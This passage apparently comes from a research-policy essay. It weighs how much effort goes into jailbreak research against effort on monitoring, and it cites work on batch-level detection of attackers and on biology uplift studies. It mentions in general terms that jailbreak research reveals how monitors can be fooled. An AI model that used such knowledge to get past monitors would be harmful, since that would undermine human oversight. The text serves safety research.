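It is harder to judge whether researchers put too much effort into jailbreaks, because nobody seems to have added up the spending. Published work does show signs of an imbalance. It tends to treat refusal as safety, and *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* notes that most defences inspect prompts and answers one at a time. The paper proposes testing whether a whole batch of requests differs from normal traffic, which is difficult when harmless requests greatly outnumber an attacker's.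 However, companies have good reasons not to publish how their monitors work, so published papers probably understate the effort put into monitoring. Some jailbreak research also helps monitoring directly by revealing how people might fool the monitors.

The gap is clearest for fraud. Fraudsters often have no refusal to overcome, so better jailbreak tests would reveal little about them. Data on how well bans work would be much more useful. In biology, researchers still need to test classifiers against jailbreaks, but they also need to know whether a model's answers help anyone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes hands-on studies of that question as rare, and many of the earlier ones had ten or fewer participants or were short.
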